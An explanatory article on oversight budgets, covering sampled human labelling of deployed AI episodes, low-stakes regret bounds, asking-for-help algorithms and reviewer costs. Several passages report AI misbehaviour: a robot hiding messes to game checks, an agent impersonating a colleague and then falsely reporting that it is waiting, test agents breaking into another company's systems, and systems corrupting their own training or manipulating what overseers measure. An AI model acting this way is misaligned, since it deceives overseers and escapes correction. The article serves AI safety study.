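# Oversight budgets: labelling a sample of an AI system's deployment episodes for retraining

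## What an oversight budget is

An oversight budget is the labour, money and time that an organisation can spend on judging what an AI system did in use, so that it can correct the system by further training. The budget is tight because a system may finish thousands of tasks while a reviewer carefully checks one. The organisation has to decide how many tasks to examine, which ones, who should examine them, and how soon the findings must be ready for training the next version.

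### A million conversations a day

Suppose a company's AI assistant handles a million customer-service conversations a day. Each conversation, from the customer's first message to the last reply, is one *episode*, and the model that writes the replies is the *policy*. The company's staff can examine 3,000 episodes a day at ten minutes each, or 500 hours of work.

The company deploys the policy and samples each day's episodes. Staff read the sampled episodes and attach a *label* to each: a score, a preference between two possible replies, or a written comment. Once a week, engineers retrain the policy on the new labels, so that replies like the ones staff marked down become rarer. They test and deploy the result, and the loop starts again. The conversations change as the assistant changes. Di Langosco and colleagues (2021) note in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that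 updating a policy while it is in use shifts the data it trains on.

In one weekly round, the *deployment volume*, N, is 7 million episodes. Staff label n = 21,000 of them, so the *labelled fraction*, f = n/N, is 0.3%. They spend ten minutes on each labelled episode and don't look at the other 99.7%. Spreading the same hours evenly over all 7 million would leave 1.8 seconds per episode, too little to read the customer's opening complaint.

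*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a small loop of this kind that Airbnb piloted on its support desk. For each case, 40 support staff saw two candidate replies from the model, chose the better one, recorded whether they would use it and why, rated the reference documents behind it, and named any document that was missing. Each person labelled about 11 cases a day alongside ordinary work, and together they labelled more than 5,000. Airbnb had previously collected labels outside live work, largely in spreadsheets, and took three months to update its models. In the pilot, an update took weeks, and the adoption rate for the model's suggestions rose by 4.5%. OpenAI similarly describes its own support desk as an operation that "continuously learns and improves".

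Airbnb's labels took less extra work than the fictional company's would. Its staff already read those conversations because they sent the replies themselves, and they had hours to reply on that channel. When an assistant answers on its own, nobody has read the conversation, so every label is extra work. At 11 labels per person per day, 3,000 daily labels would take part of the working day of about 270 people.

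### Why training continues after release

The company could instead train its assistant thoroughly, release it and do no further training. One danger is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a model receives correct feedback throughout training but still learns a goal that merely happens to fit the training cases (Shah, Varma and colleagues, *Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022). In new situations, the model keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

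The company wants the assistant to solve customers' problems, but if nearly all its training conversations were about late parcels, it might learn to offer refunds instead. The labels would not distinguish the two goals until customers wrote about something else. More varied training data helps, but Shah and colleagues think a core difficulty is anticipating every relevant kind of variety before release.

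Paul Christiano, a researcher who wrote a series of posts on overseeing AI in the mid-2010s, concluded that training data should come from deployment itself. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, hosted on Arbital, he explains that the usual process of collecting data, training and then deploying can fail because the world changes or because the training data contains accidental patterns that do not hold elsewhere. He proposes labelling a random subset of live cases and continuing to train on them. Each case is chosen for labelling only after the system has acted on it. If the system cannot predict which cases will be chosen, it cannot behave differently on them, so good behaviour on those cases is evidence about all the others. With weekly retraining, the training data matches deployment less closely than in Christiano's ideal, because one week's labels train a policy that will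 serve the next week's customers.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) relies on the same remedy. It sets out what a developer would have to show before trusting an AI system to do research inside an AI company. A system that seemed honest in training might have been pretending, or might drift once its tasks change, so the developer keeps training it during deployment with the same rewards. Every answer goes through a debate between AI systems, which removes the need to sample but requires trusting a simulated human judge. The argument covers only *low-stakes* settings, where no small number of decisions matters much.

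Correction can come too late to prevent damage. Shah and colleagues placed an agent in a simulated grid where it earned reward by chopping trees, and where trees grew back faster the more of them remained. In most copies of the grid, the agent cut down every tree and then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the experimenters set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent wiped out the trees permanently. The agent did this damage before it learned to avoid it, even though it saw its reward at every step.

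### Reward on a few episodes

In *Human in counterfactual loop*, another Arbital post, Christiano takes the idea to an extreme by making the sample tiny. Each time an autonomous system needs a human judgement, it acts on its prediction of what a person would say. With a probability of, say, 0.001%, a person also studies the decision and gives feedback, possibly long after the event. One overseer can then cover many machines and spend hours on a choice that a machine made in a second.

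Christiano gives two reasons for keeping the probability of review above zero. Overseers who never step in forget their job, and the system needs some real judgements to learn to predict them. The second reason matters more for weak systems, which may predict people's judgements badly unless they consult people regularly. He also considered using the reviews for the decisions that would teach the system most, as Kumar (2016) reports in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, which funded the work.

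Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) defined sampled oversight as a research problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, drawing on an informal essay by one of them. Their example is an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, the robot would be judged by how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody has time to do that after every cleaning. Developers therefore rely on easier checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, which a robot can pass by sweeping the mess under a rug.

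Amodei and colleagues propose *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding good results. In the semi-supervised version, the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes, which may be chosen at random or requested by the agent, but its performance on every episode still counts. The simplest approach would learn only from the labelled episodes, and Amodei and colleagues expect that to be very slow. They would rather use the few labels to learn which easily obtained signals predict the reward, and under what conditions. A cleaning robot might find that a user's answer to "is the room clean?" is a good guide to the result of a detailed inspection, and later that visible dirt is a rougher but still useful one. Hiding a mess would then gain the robot little, because these signals no longer predict the real reward when the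 mess is hidden.

As a first experiment, they suggested simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, with the reward present on a random 10% of episodes. A year later, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari games and simulated robot movement without access to the game score or built-in reward. Instead, people without special expertise compared pairs of segments of the agent's behaviour, and their feedback covered less than 1% of its interactions. About an hour of human time was enough to teach some novel behaviours.

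The fractions in these works imply very different workloads for the support desk. The last column assumes Airbnb's pace of 11 labels per person per day.

| Where the fraction comes from | Labelled fraction | Episodes a day, out of a million | People labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment suggested by Amodei and colleagues | 10% | 100,000 | about 9,100 |
| Upper limit reported by Christiano and colleagues | 1% | 10,000 | about 910 |
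| The fictional support desk | 0.3% | 3,000 | about 270 |
| The coin in *Human in counterfactual loop* | 0.001% | 10 | 1 |

These percentages do not transfer directly. The 2017 figure counts moments of play in a simulator, where similar situations recur often, while a support desk deals with new products, new rules and unusual customers. A learner also needs enough informative labels more than it needs a particular share of episodes labelled. A tiny share of a huge volume can be a large number, but a tiny share of ten conversations a day gives very few labels. Christiano's coin makes sense only for a system that already predicts human judgement well.

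### Cost, quality and delay

*Scalable oversight* is the problem of judging an AI system's actions even when the system is very capable. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, thinks that in the central case people would understand any given action if they spent long enough on it, but there are too many actions to spend that long on each. A developer therefore has to set a budget per action, which determines how subtle a fault its overseers can detect. Researchers often discuss scalable oversight as if the difficulty were instead that no human could understand the actions.

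A comment under the post gives the example of an AI system that submits a change to a company's software. The reviewer must both rate the work and decide whether it plants a security hole, which means understanding parts of the existing code, the tests the system added, and possibly the whole record of what it did. At the support desk, a ten-minute review will catch a rude reply or an obviously wrong refund. But a reviewer may notice a confident misstatement of the returns policy only by checking the customer's account against the rules in force that day.

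The cost of a label and the labelled fraction pull against each other. If B is the labour available in one round and c the labour that one label takes, then

f = B / (cN).

The support desk has B = 3,500 hours a week and c = 10 minutes, so it can label 0.3% of its episodes. If the company spent an hour on each label instead, it would get 3,500 labels a week and a labelled fraction of 0.05%. Shlegeris thinks people neglect the possibility that this would be better. If larger models learn more from each example, the best way to train very capable ones might be to use far fewer labels than developers use now and put far more effort into each. He called for research on the question.

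The quality of a label is how closely it matches the judgement an expert with enough time would give. Spending more time on each label is one way to raise it, and Airbnb found others. When its staff labelled during live work, reviewers judged the staff's preferences consistent with what they sent to customers at a rate of 0.83, against 0.64 for the earlier offline labels. Zhao and colleagues also had a language model screen the labelled examples before training. It discarded 34.5% of those meant for the reply-writing model and 14.3% of those meant for the models that find reference documents. The screening improved document search and citations but did not significantly change how helpful the replies were. A count of labels can therefore overstate how many usable examples a budget produces. If the support desk lost examples at the higher rate, fewer than 2,000 of its 3,000 a day would remain.

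The last quantity is *latency*, k, the delay between an episode and the moment the policy has been retrained on it. Shlegeris distinguishes oversight that falls short because its throughput is too low, so the budget covers too few labels, from oversight of the same quality that falls short because its latency is too high, so the labels arrive too late. Late labels make continued training less effective, and they keep the AI system waiting when a person must approve an action before it happens.

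Suppose the returns policy changes on the first day of a round and the assistant starts giving a wrong answer in one of every thousand conversations, which misinforms 1,000 customers a day. A random sample of 3,000 conversations will contain about three of these errors, so staff will probably notice within a day or two. If retraining and testing take two days after the week closes, the fault lasts nine days and reaches 9,000 people. On Airbnb's old three-month cycle, it would reach roughly 90,000. Hiring more reviewers would hardly change either figure, because the delay comes from the retraining schedule. Faster retraining would not help with a fault so rare that the sample never contains it.

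Labelling time adds little to latency because reviewers work in parallel. Spending an hour on each episode reduces the number of labels but adds almost nothing to a delay of a week. Zhao and colleagues tested a short postponement on about 2,000 cases, comparing labels that staff made during a conversation with labels they made after it ended. Agreement was practically the same for preferences, adoption decisions and ratings of documents. It fell only when staff had to name missing documents, from 76.5% during the conversation to 63.9% afterwards.

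## Deciding whether a sample is enough: low-stakes and high-stakes decisions

Whether sampling is enough depends on how much harm the system can do between one retraining and the next. The support desk can tolerate nine days of wrong answers about returns, because each misled customer loses a few dollars and the company can apologise and pay them back. Nine days of refunds going to the wrong bank accounts would be far worse, and labelling 3,000 conversations a day would not prevent it, because staff read the sample after the money has gone.

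### Christiano's argument

In 2021 Christiano described when continued training on live cases should be enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

When the inputs change, a system may behave badly until it is retrained on the new cases. If each bad decision does little harm, the total harm during that period is small too, so nobody has to foresee the difficult cases before release. Suppose no conversation at the support desk can do more than $10 of harm. The returns fault then costs at most $90,000 over its 9,000 conversations. A dozen such faults a year would cost at most about $1.1 million, compared with up to $3.65 billion if all of the year's 365 million conversations went wrong.

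Christiano also states the argument formally. At each step t from 1 to T, the system receives an input x[t] and produces an output y[t]. The argument uses three quantities.

- U[t](y) is the expected utility if the system outputs y at step t and an *aligned* system, one that does what its overseers want, makes every later decision. If a wrong answer on Monday leads a customer to close her account in March, that loss counts against Monday's answer.
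- ρ is the largest possible difference between U[t](y) and U[t](y′) for any two outputs, which is the most that one decision can cost.
- k is the latency in steps. Engineers can train the system on everything up to step t before it has to decide at step t + k.

The goal is a total utility over T steps within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would achieve, where O means "up to a constant factor" and ρk is the damage that the system could do before retraining corrects it. The allowed average shortfall per step shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so running the system four times as long halves it.

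The proof begins by splitting the total shortfall into single steps. Let y*[t] be the output that the aligned model would choose at step t. Producing y[t] and behaving well ever after is the same as reaching the next step and behaving well from there, so U[t](y[t]) = U[t+1](y*[t+1]). When one adds up the gaps at every step, the middle terms cancel:

U[0](y*[0]) − U[T](y[T]) = Σ ( U[t](y*[t]) − U[t](y[t]) ).

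The left side is the utility that a system aligned throughout would have achieved minus the utility that the real system achieved. The right side is a sum of small gaps, one per decision, and training can reduce each of them.

Christiano then borrows from *online learning*, the theory of learners that must act while they learn. Its central measure is *regret*, which is how much worse a learner does in total than a good comparison policy would on the same inputs. A bound on regret holds for any inputs in any order, so next month's conversations need not resemble last month's. Christiano therefore thinks that changing inputs are not a worry when the stakes are low.

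Mathematicians have proved the √T guarantee for gradient descent, the standard training method, when the loss is convex (shaped like a single bowl), but Christiano conjectures that something similar holds for neural networks. He reasons that a training method too weak to find the best model would limit aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. One reader objected that users care how the system compares with whatever they would have used instead, which for the support desk would be human staff.

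### Why a random sample keeps the argument intact

Christiano's argument requires a training signal that is *unbiased*, meaning correct on average, and a random sample can supply one without a label on every decision. Staff label each episode with probability f, multiply each label by 1/f, and count unlabelled episodes as zero. If an episode's true loss is ℓ, its expected contribution is f × (ℓ/f) + (1 − f) × 0, which equals ℓ.

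Suppose 20,000 of a day's million replies are bad. A sample of 3,000 will contain about 60 of them, and each stands for 333 replies, so the estimated total is about 20,000. Chance will typically make the estimate too high or too low by about 2,600. This random error, called *variance*, is the only drawback of sampling at random. It makes the assistant look too good on some days and too bad on others, so it averages out over many rounds of training.

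*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for online learning. Suppose a learner has regret of at most R(T) over T steps when it sees the correct answer after every step. If it instead sees each answer with probability n/T, and ignores the steps without one, its regret is at most (T/n) × R(n). When R(T) grows like √T, the bound increases by a factor of 1/√f, where f = n/T is the fraction of steps labelled. At the support desk's 0.3%, the factor is about 18. Cutting the number of labels to a hundredth makes the bound ten times larger.

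The proof requires the coin to be independent of what the learner did. The learner must act before it has any information about whether the episode will be checked, a condition Christiano put on live sampling in his Arbital post. Staff can easily break this independence. If they skip the longest conversations because each takes half an hour, faults in those conversations never enter the training data, and no weighting can correct for the omission. With one fixed f, the weights rescale every label equally, so they matter only when some episodes have a higher chance of review than others.

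### The bound in dollars

Suppose the support desk retrains fast enough that its latency is one day, and that any conversation can cost at most $10. If one conversation is one step, ρ is $10, k is a million and T is 365 million. The bound is then about $191 billion, which is 52 times everything at stake in the year and so too large to be useful.

If one day is one step instead, its million replies count as a single large decision. The most a day can cost is $10 million, k is 1 and T is 365, so the bound is about $191 million, or 5% of the total at stake. The bound changes only because of the choice of step. Counting each conversation as a step multiplies the loss by a delay of a million steps and does not account for the million new cases that arrive during the delay.

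The table repeats the sum for the nine-day latency of the weekly schedule.

| Latency | One step is | ρ | k | T | ρk√T | Share of $3.65bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | a conversation | $10 | 1,000,000 | 365 million | $191bn | 52 times over |
| One day | a day | $10m | 1 | 365 | $191m | 5% |
| Nine days | a day | $10m | 9 | 365 | $1.7bn | 47% |
| Nine days | nine days | $90m | 1 | about 41 | $573m | 16% |

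The most useful step is as long as the latency, because shorter steps increase k and longer ones increase ρ without reducing k any further. With steps of that length, the share at risk is the square root of the ratio of latency to period, so a three-month cycle like Airbnb's old one would give a bound of about half of everything at stake in a year.

These figures omit the constant factor, so they can rank schedules but not forecast losses. They also allow a rough comparison of delay with sparse labelling. If the desk labelled every conversation and retrained instantly, the bound would be $10 × √T, or about $191,000. Labelling only 0.3% of conversations would raise it to $3.5 million, while labelling all of them with a one-day delay would raise it to $191 million. By this estimate, the company should speed up its retraining before it hires more reviewers. But the missing constant grows with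 the amount a model has to learn, which is large for a language model, so the true cost of having few labels is probably much higher than estimated here.

### Where the premises can fail

The harm may be larger than the company assumed. ρ is a maximum, so it depends on the worst thing the assistant could do in a conversation, even if it rarely does it. If the assistant could lose $1,000 in any conversation, the bound would still be 5% of the total at stake, because the bound and the total would both grow a hundredfold. But a single bad day could now cost $1 billion, and a good average over the year doesn't help a company that has already gone bankrupt. The company therefore needs to compare ρk, in dollars, with its reserves.

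Christiano gave a more extreme case on AXRP, Filan's podcast about reducing risks from AI. He imagined a system that works well on ordinary cases but starts trying to kill everyone in one of every quadrillion decisions. At the support desk's pace, a quadrillion conversations would take 2.7 million years. Systems that together made a trillion decisions a day would reach that number in under three years, and any sample that people could afford to label would probably contain no warning. He concludes that an average-case guarantee can't limit harm of this kind. For high-stakes decisions, he sees a separate research problem of building a system that does nothing catastrophic even in rare or unfamiliar situations.

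An AI system can also do harm before retraining can correct it. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI.

A third premise is that the system can't corrupt its own training. Christiano's definition requires that no AI system can quickly interfere with the training process or seize control of resources from people. At the support desk, this means the assistant must not be able to edit stored conversations, choose which ones staff see, or otherwise influence the reviewers. A reader wondered whether assuming low stakes would favour training methods that themselves raise the stakes. In a separate exchange with another reader, Christiano said that the assumption concerns the problem a developer faces in the world, and that a developer whose own algorithm introduces high stakes has to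 deal with them. He made a similar point to Filan, saying he likes dividing the problem this way because an assumption about the environment is hard to abuse, whereas a researcher who assumes that part of the algorithm works will tend to push all the difficulty into that part.

Christiano himself raises the possibility of slow harm. If a world had so many safeguards that any big change had to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days, every decision would be low-stakes. AI systems could still do enormous damage there if people couldn't understand the combined effect of the pieces. In the interview he compared people in this position to a very rich person who gives orders to subordinates, finds that nothing ever happens, and can't work out whom to hold responsible.

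Suppose the assistant learns to word its answers so that customers claim slightly less than they are owed, losing an average of 50 cents a conversation. No reviewer would mark down any single reply, but customers would lose $182 million in a year. The argument fails here because the reviewer's score leaves out the 50 cents, which U[t] would include if anyone could compute it. Retraining can't remove a fault that the labels never record, so the loss grows in proportion to time, while the bound grows only with the square root of time. Random sampling doesn't help, because it makes the signal match the average label, which also leaves out the loss.

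Christiano's formal argument assumes a perfect objective, but he concedes that nobody will have one, since the right decision may depend on facts that come to light years later. He therefore lowers the aim to doing as well as the aligned model in expectation, given what people believe at the time. Another reader pointed out that the model no longer has to generalise safely to new situations, because it retrains on them, but the overseers have to judge them correctly from the start.

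Waiting for results makes judging easier because it takes less foresight. In the interview, Christiano gives the example of an AI system that writes emails for him. He could judge an email when he reads the draft, after his friend replies, or by the state of the friendship three years later. But he thinks later judgements leave more room for the system to manipulate whatever he measures. They also lengthen the latency. If the support desk waited 30 days to see whether each customer complained, a one-day latency would become 31 days, and the share at risk in the bound would rise from 5% to 29%.

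A reader who later returned to Christiano's argument wrote that existing techniques were good enough to declare victory on low-stakes alignment, though edge cases ruled out anything like a formal proof. In support, the reader also noted that many accounts of AI risk now depend on deceptive systems that change the world abruptly and irreversibly. The reader cited no experiment. The claim is most plausible for work where a reviewer can recognise a bad result, and it doesn't address the 50-cent fault.

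### Sorting a system's actions

An organisation can apply these tests to each kind of action its system can take. Sorting by action works better than sorting by episode because one conversation may include both a harmless answer and a dangerous payment.

1. List every action the system has permission to take, including those it has never taken.
2. For each one, estimate the largest loss that a single instance could cause, and how many instances the system could carry out before a corrected version replaces it. Multiply the two.
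3. Add the products together, starting with the smallest. Actions that fit within a loss the organisation could survive can go ahead, with a sample for review afterwards. The others need a person's approval first, or a tighter limit.
4. Take away any permission to alter the logs, the choice of sample, the labels or the retraining, whatever the sums come to.
5. For each action that passes, ask whether a reviewer looking at one case could recognise the harm. If not, track a total over time as well, such as the average refund per claim.

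Suppose the support desk could survive a loss of $150 million, and its latency is nine days.

| Action | Worst loss each | Number a day | Worst loss in nine days | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of up to $500 | $500 | 5,000 | $22.5m | Sample afterwards |
| Answer a question | $10 | 1,000,000 | $90m | Sample afterwards |
| Change the bank account for payments | $20,000 | 2,000 | $360m | Approve beforehand |
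| Edit a stored conversation | Could hide any other fault | – | – | Remove the permission |

The first two rows add up to $112.5 million, which is within the limit. These figures assume the worst case, in which every reply and every refund goes as wrong as it can. A less strict test would need evidence that the system's faults don't all happen at once, but copies of a single model tend to share their faults.

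Approving 2,000 account changes a day at ten minutes each takes 333 of the desk's 500 hours. The remaining 167 hours reduce the sample from 3,000 conversations to 1,000. The company might do better to make account changes less dangerous. If it capped payments to a newly changed account at $500 for the first few weeks, the worst loss from account changes would fall to $9 million. That is within the limit, so no one would have to approve the changes in advance.

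An action needs approval beforehand if it could cause a loss that later good behaviour can't make up for. Being irreversible isn't enough on its own. A refund desk may never recover a mistaken $5 refund, but it can afford thousands of them.

### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

Where caps won't work, the company could let the system decide when to call a person. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when this can be safe. At each step an agent sees an input and either acts or asks a *mentor*, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period. It never sees the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

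A small failure rate lowers a product of probabilities much more than it lowers an average. If each of the desk's 2,000 daily account changes had a 99.99% chance of being safe, the chance of a day without disaster would be 82%, and the chance of nine such days in a row would be about 17%.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent can't use an answer about one section to learn about the others. With a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, the agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and about 450,000 of its actions will be wrong. In their construction, each wrong action carries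 an average risk of 0.0025%, so the agent's chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about one in 80,000.

A positive result needs two assumptions. The first, *local generalization*, is that advice about one case can be applied to a similar case with a loss of safety at most proportional to the distance between them. A doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably holds for a 3.1 mm spot. The second is that the mentor's policy belongs to a set that ordinary online methods could learn if no catastrophe were possible. Formally, either the set must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or it must have a finite VC dimension and the inputs must not be too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of answers a set of policies can fit.

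Plaut and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight on each candidate policy. It asks the mentor at random moments and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the answers. It also asks before taking any action that the mentor has not already chosen for a similar input. The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the questions about unfamiliar inputs limit how much harm each mistake can do. As the time period grows, the rate of asking and the gap between the agent's and the mentor's chances of avoiding catastrophe both approach zero. This guarantees only that the agent becomes about as safe as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe for some use, it may be better not to use AI there at all.

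That agent only has to avoid disaster. In the 2025 sequel, Plaut and colleagues also require it to do useful work, in a world where its actions determine which situations it meets next and nobody resets it after a mistake. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same point and chooses their own actions. Many earlier measures compare the two only in situations that the agent reaches, so an agent that has ruined everything looks perfect, because no one could do better from there. Under similar assumptions, they prove that the agent's average shortfall per step and its rate of asking for help both still go to zero.

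The share of steps on which the agent asks a question goes to zero very slowly. Over T steps, the number of questions grows roughly as T^((2m+1)/(2m+2)), where m is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the agent would ask about 3% of the time if m is 1, 53% if m is 10 and 93% if m is 100. Describing a customer's request to change a bank account could easily take more than ten dimensions. The agent in the proof starts with no knowledge, and Plaut and colleagues expect that giving it existing data first could improve these figures considerably. They say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it has to measure perfectly how far each situation is from earlier ones. That would take a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, which nobody has built.

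The support desk could still copy the structure. Staff would approve every account change at first, then let the assistant make changes that closely resemble ones they have already approved. This would depend on the company's imperfect measure of resemblance, so staff should keep checking a random share of the familiar-looking changes before they take effect.

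## What one careful label takes

The support desk's budget has so far been based on ten minutes per careful label. The actual time depends on how much of an episode the reviewer has to judge and what they must look up to do so. Researchers have timed reviewers at about a minute for a short passage of text and almost two hours for a piece of professional work.

### A reply, a step or a whole run

An organisation samples whole episodes, but a reviewer can label a smaller piece of one. For a chatbot, the natural piece is a single reply. To judge it, the reviewer needs the conversation up to that point, the customer's order and that day's returns policy.

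The choice is harder when the system is an *agent*, which takes many actions in a row, such as searching files, running programs and sending messages. An agent's episode is called a *run*. A reviewer can label the whole run, which shows engineers whether the result was good, or a single step, which shows them what to correct.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Anyone who read only the end of the log would see an agent waiting and miss the renamed account, which the agent never changed back.

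Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs and found that the first fault typically came 18% of the way through, long before the failure became visible. Human labellers had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of these runs, and the first fault came before the marked step in 37 of those 88. The figures are uncertain, because a language model did the new analysis and rated its confidence as high in fewer than half the cases. But if they are roughly right, a reviewer has to read from the beginning to label even one step correctly, so labelling steps saves little reading.

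The reviewer also needs to see more than the agent's own messages. In 72% of the failed runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the failure, and often no agent acted on it. In 26 of 58 runs by one team of agents, a content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent wrote. A reviewer who couldn't see the software's error messages would blame an agent for that answer.

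Reviewers also need to know which question to answer. In *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a test of whether coding agents do unnecessary defensive work, the raters were software engineers with at least five years' experience. The researchers asked them to imagine that they were responsible for the task and had to decide whether to use the agent's output. The raters were also told to assume that the agent had completed the task correctly, so that they wouldn't spend time checking for bugs, which the study wasn't measuring.

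### Minutes and dollars

The best measurement of expert review time comes from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which tested AI models on work from 44 occupations, such as reports, spreadsheets and slides. People experienced in each occupation read the request and its reference files, then ranked two or more finished pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. The first time an expert graded a given task, it took 109 minutes on average, about a quarter of the 404 minutes needed to do the task from scratch.

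A review cost $86, or about $47 an hour, at the median wage for each occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues think the true cost was probably higher, because they recruited unusually experienced people. The $86 also excludes the cost of the interviews, background checks, training and quiz that their experts had to get through.

Simpler judgements take far less time. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked crowdworkers to tag short quotations, averaging 592 characters, with themes from a list. Without AI help, tagging a quotation took 54 seconds in one set and 72 in another. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, timed people who used a coding agent to write short Python functions and had to check that the results were right. When the agent's code contained a hidden error, people spent 5.8 minutes on average if they missed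 it and 10.8 if they found and fixed it.

The table applies the $47 rate to all of these, although crowdworkers would cost less. The last row assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Wang and colleagues left out logs longer than 200,000 characters because they thought nobody could read one in a single pass.

| What the reviewer judges | What they need to see | Time | Cost at $47 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
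| Themes in a short quotation (Schroeder and colleagues) | The quotation and the list of themes | 54–72 seconds | $0.70–$0.95 |
| A short Python function (Dissanayake and colleagues) | The requirements, the code and their own tests | 6–11 minutes, including any fix | $4.60–$8.50 |
| A support conversation (assumed) | The conversation, the account and the rules | 10 minutes | $8 |
| Professional work (Patwardhan and colleagues) | The request, the reference files and the finished work | 109 minutes | $86 |
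| An agent's log of 200,000 characters (estimated) | The whole log | At least 2¼ hours | $105 |

A careful label from one reviewer costs roughly $5 to $100, and Patwardhan and colleagues used three graders per piece of work. If the support desk's assistant began to produce the kind of work they graded, 3,500 hours a week would be enough for about 1,900 labels instead of 21,000. With three graders per episode, the desk could label only about 640 episodes a week.

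### When reviewers disagree

Two careful people often reach different verdicts on the same work. The experts in GDPval agreed with each other 71% of the time. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of security flaws in code written by agents, two raters judged 35 whole runs and gave the same verdict on 28. They would have matched on about 16 by chance, given how often each rater used each verdict.

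Some disagreement between labellers is error. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, separate such errors from plausible differences between people who both understood the case. In one method they describe for telling the two apart, labellers give a reason for each label and, in a second round, people judge whether the reasons are valid. Where the difference is genuine, the organisation can record, for example, that seven in ten reviewers approved a reply, and train on that proportion instead of the majority's verdict.

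Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, gives the example of a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but omits the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the facts are right, and another fails it because a citizen who followed it would apply too late. She thinks someone should find the cause of each disagreement. If a reviewer overlooked a date, the label needs correcting. If the instructions didn't mention deadlines, they need rewriting and earlier batches need rechecking. If the question was ambiguous, the chatbot should have asked for clarification. If reviewers split over whether to offer a refund at once or try to fix the product first, the company has to choose, because that is a business decision. She also warns that reviewers who share a misunderstanding will agree and still be wrong.

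When a case has one right answer, extra reviewers help predictably. Suppose there are two possible verdicts, and each reviewer independently picks the right one with probability a. Two reviewers then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². If they agree 71% of the time, a is about 0.82. A majority of three such reviewers would be right 92% of the time, and a majority of five 96%.

But a budget spent on second and third opinions covers fewer episodes. Suppose the desk wants to estimate average quality from a fixed total of R ratings, with r raters on each episode. The variance of its estimate is

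(r·s² + e²) / R,

where s² is how much episodes really differ in quality and e² is the variance that reviewers' errors add. Increasing r makes the result worse, because it means fewer different episodes. If s² and e² are equal, three raters per episode double the variance compared with one.

Using one rater per episode is therefore best for estimating an average, but it works poorly for training when faults are rare. Suppose 2% of episodes are bad and reviewers mislabel 5% of the episodes they see. In a day's sample of 3,000, they will flag about 57 of the 60 bad episodes, along with 147 good ones. Training on those labels would mostly punish good replies. Having a second person check the 204 flagged episodes takes 34 of the day's 500 hours and leaves only about seven good ones flagged. The second check can't recover the three bad episodes that the first reviewers passed.

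### The Google and Rochester study

In *Forest vs Tree* (2025), Pandita, Korn and colleagues from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology asked how to divide a fixed number of ratings between items and raters, and when a test can reliably show that one AI model is better than another.

The researchers built a simulator from real ratings in which people had judged the same item several times. It generates answers from a pool of human raters and from two models, one of which is worse by a set amount. It then scores both models against the human answers and calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if the models were equally good. They repeated this with budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and up to 500 raters per item, and counted a result as reliable when the p-value was 0.05 or less.

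The real ratings came from five datasets. *Toxicity* contains 107,620 social media comments. *DICES* contains 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety. *D3code* contains 4,554 items that people in 21 countries rated for offensiveness. The other two contain answers to different questions about the same 2,000 job-related tweets.

The best division of the budget between items and raters depended on how the test scored the models. *Accuracy* measures whether a model matches the most common human answer. *Total variation* measures how far the model's spread of answers is from people's, so a comment that splits people evenly counts differently from one that nearly everyone condemns. The table gives the smallest budget that produced a reliable result with the simulator's error setting at 0.3. The number of items is the budget divided by the raters per item.

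| Dataset | Accuracy: ratings | Raters per item | Items | Total variation: ratings | Raters per item | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 120 | 8 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 80 | 6 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,250 | 1,000 | 140 | 7 |
| Jobs, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 250 | 40 | 6 |
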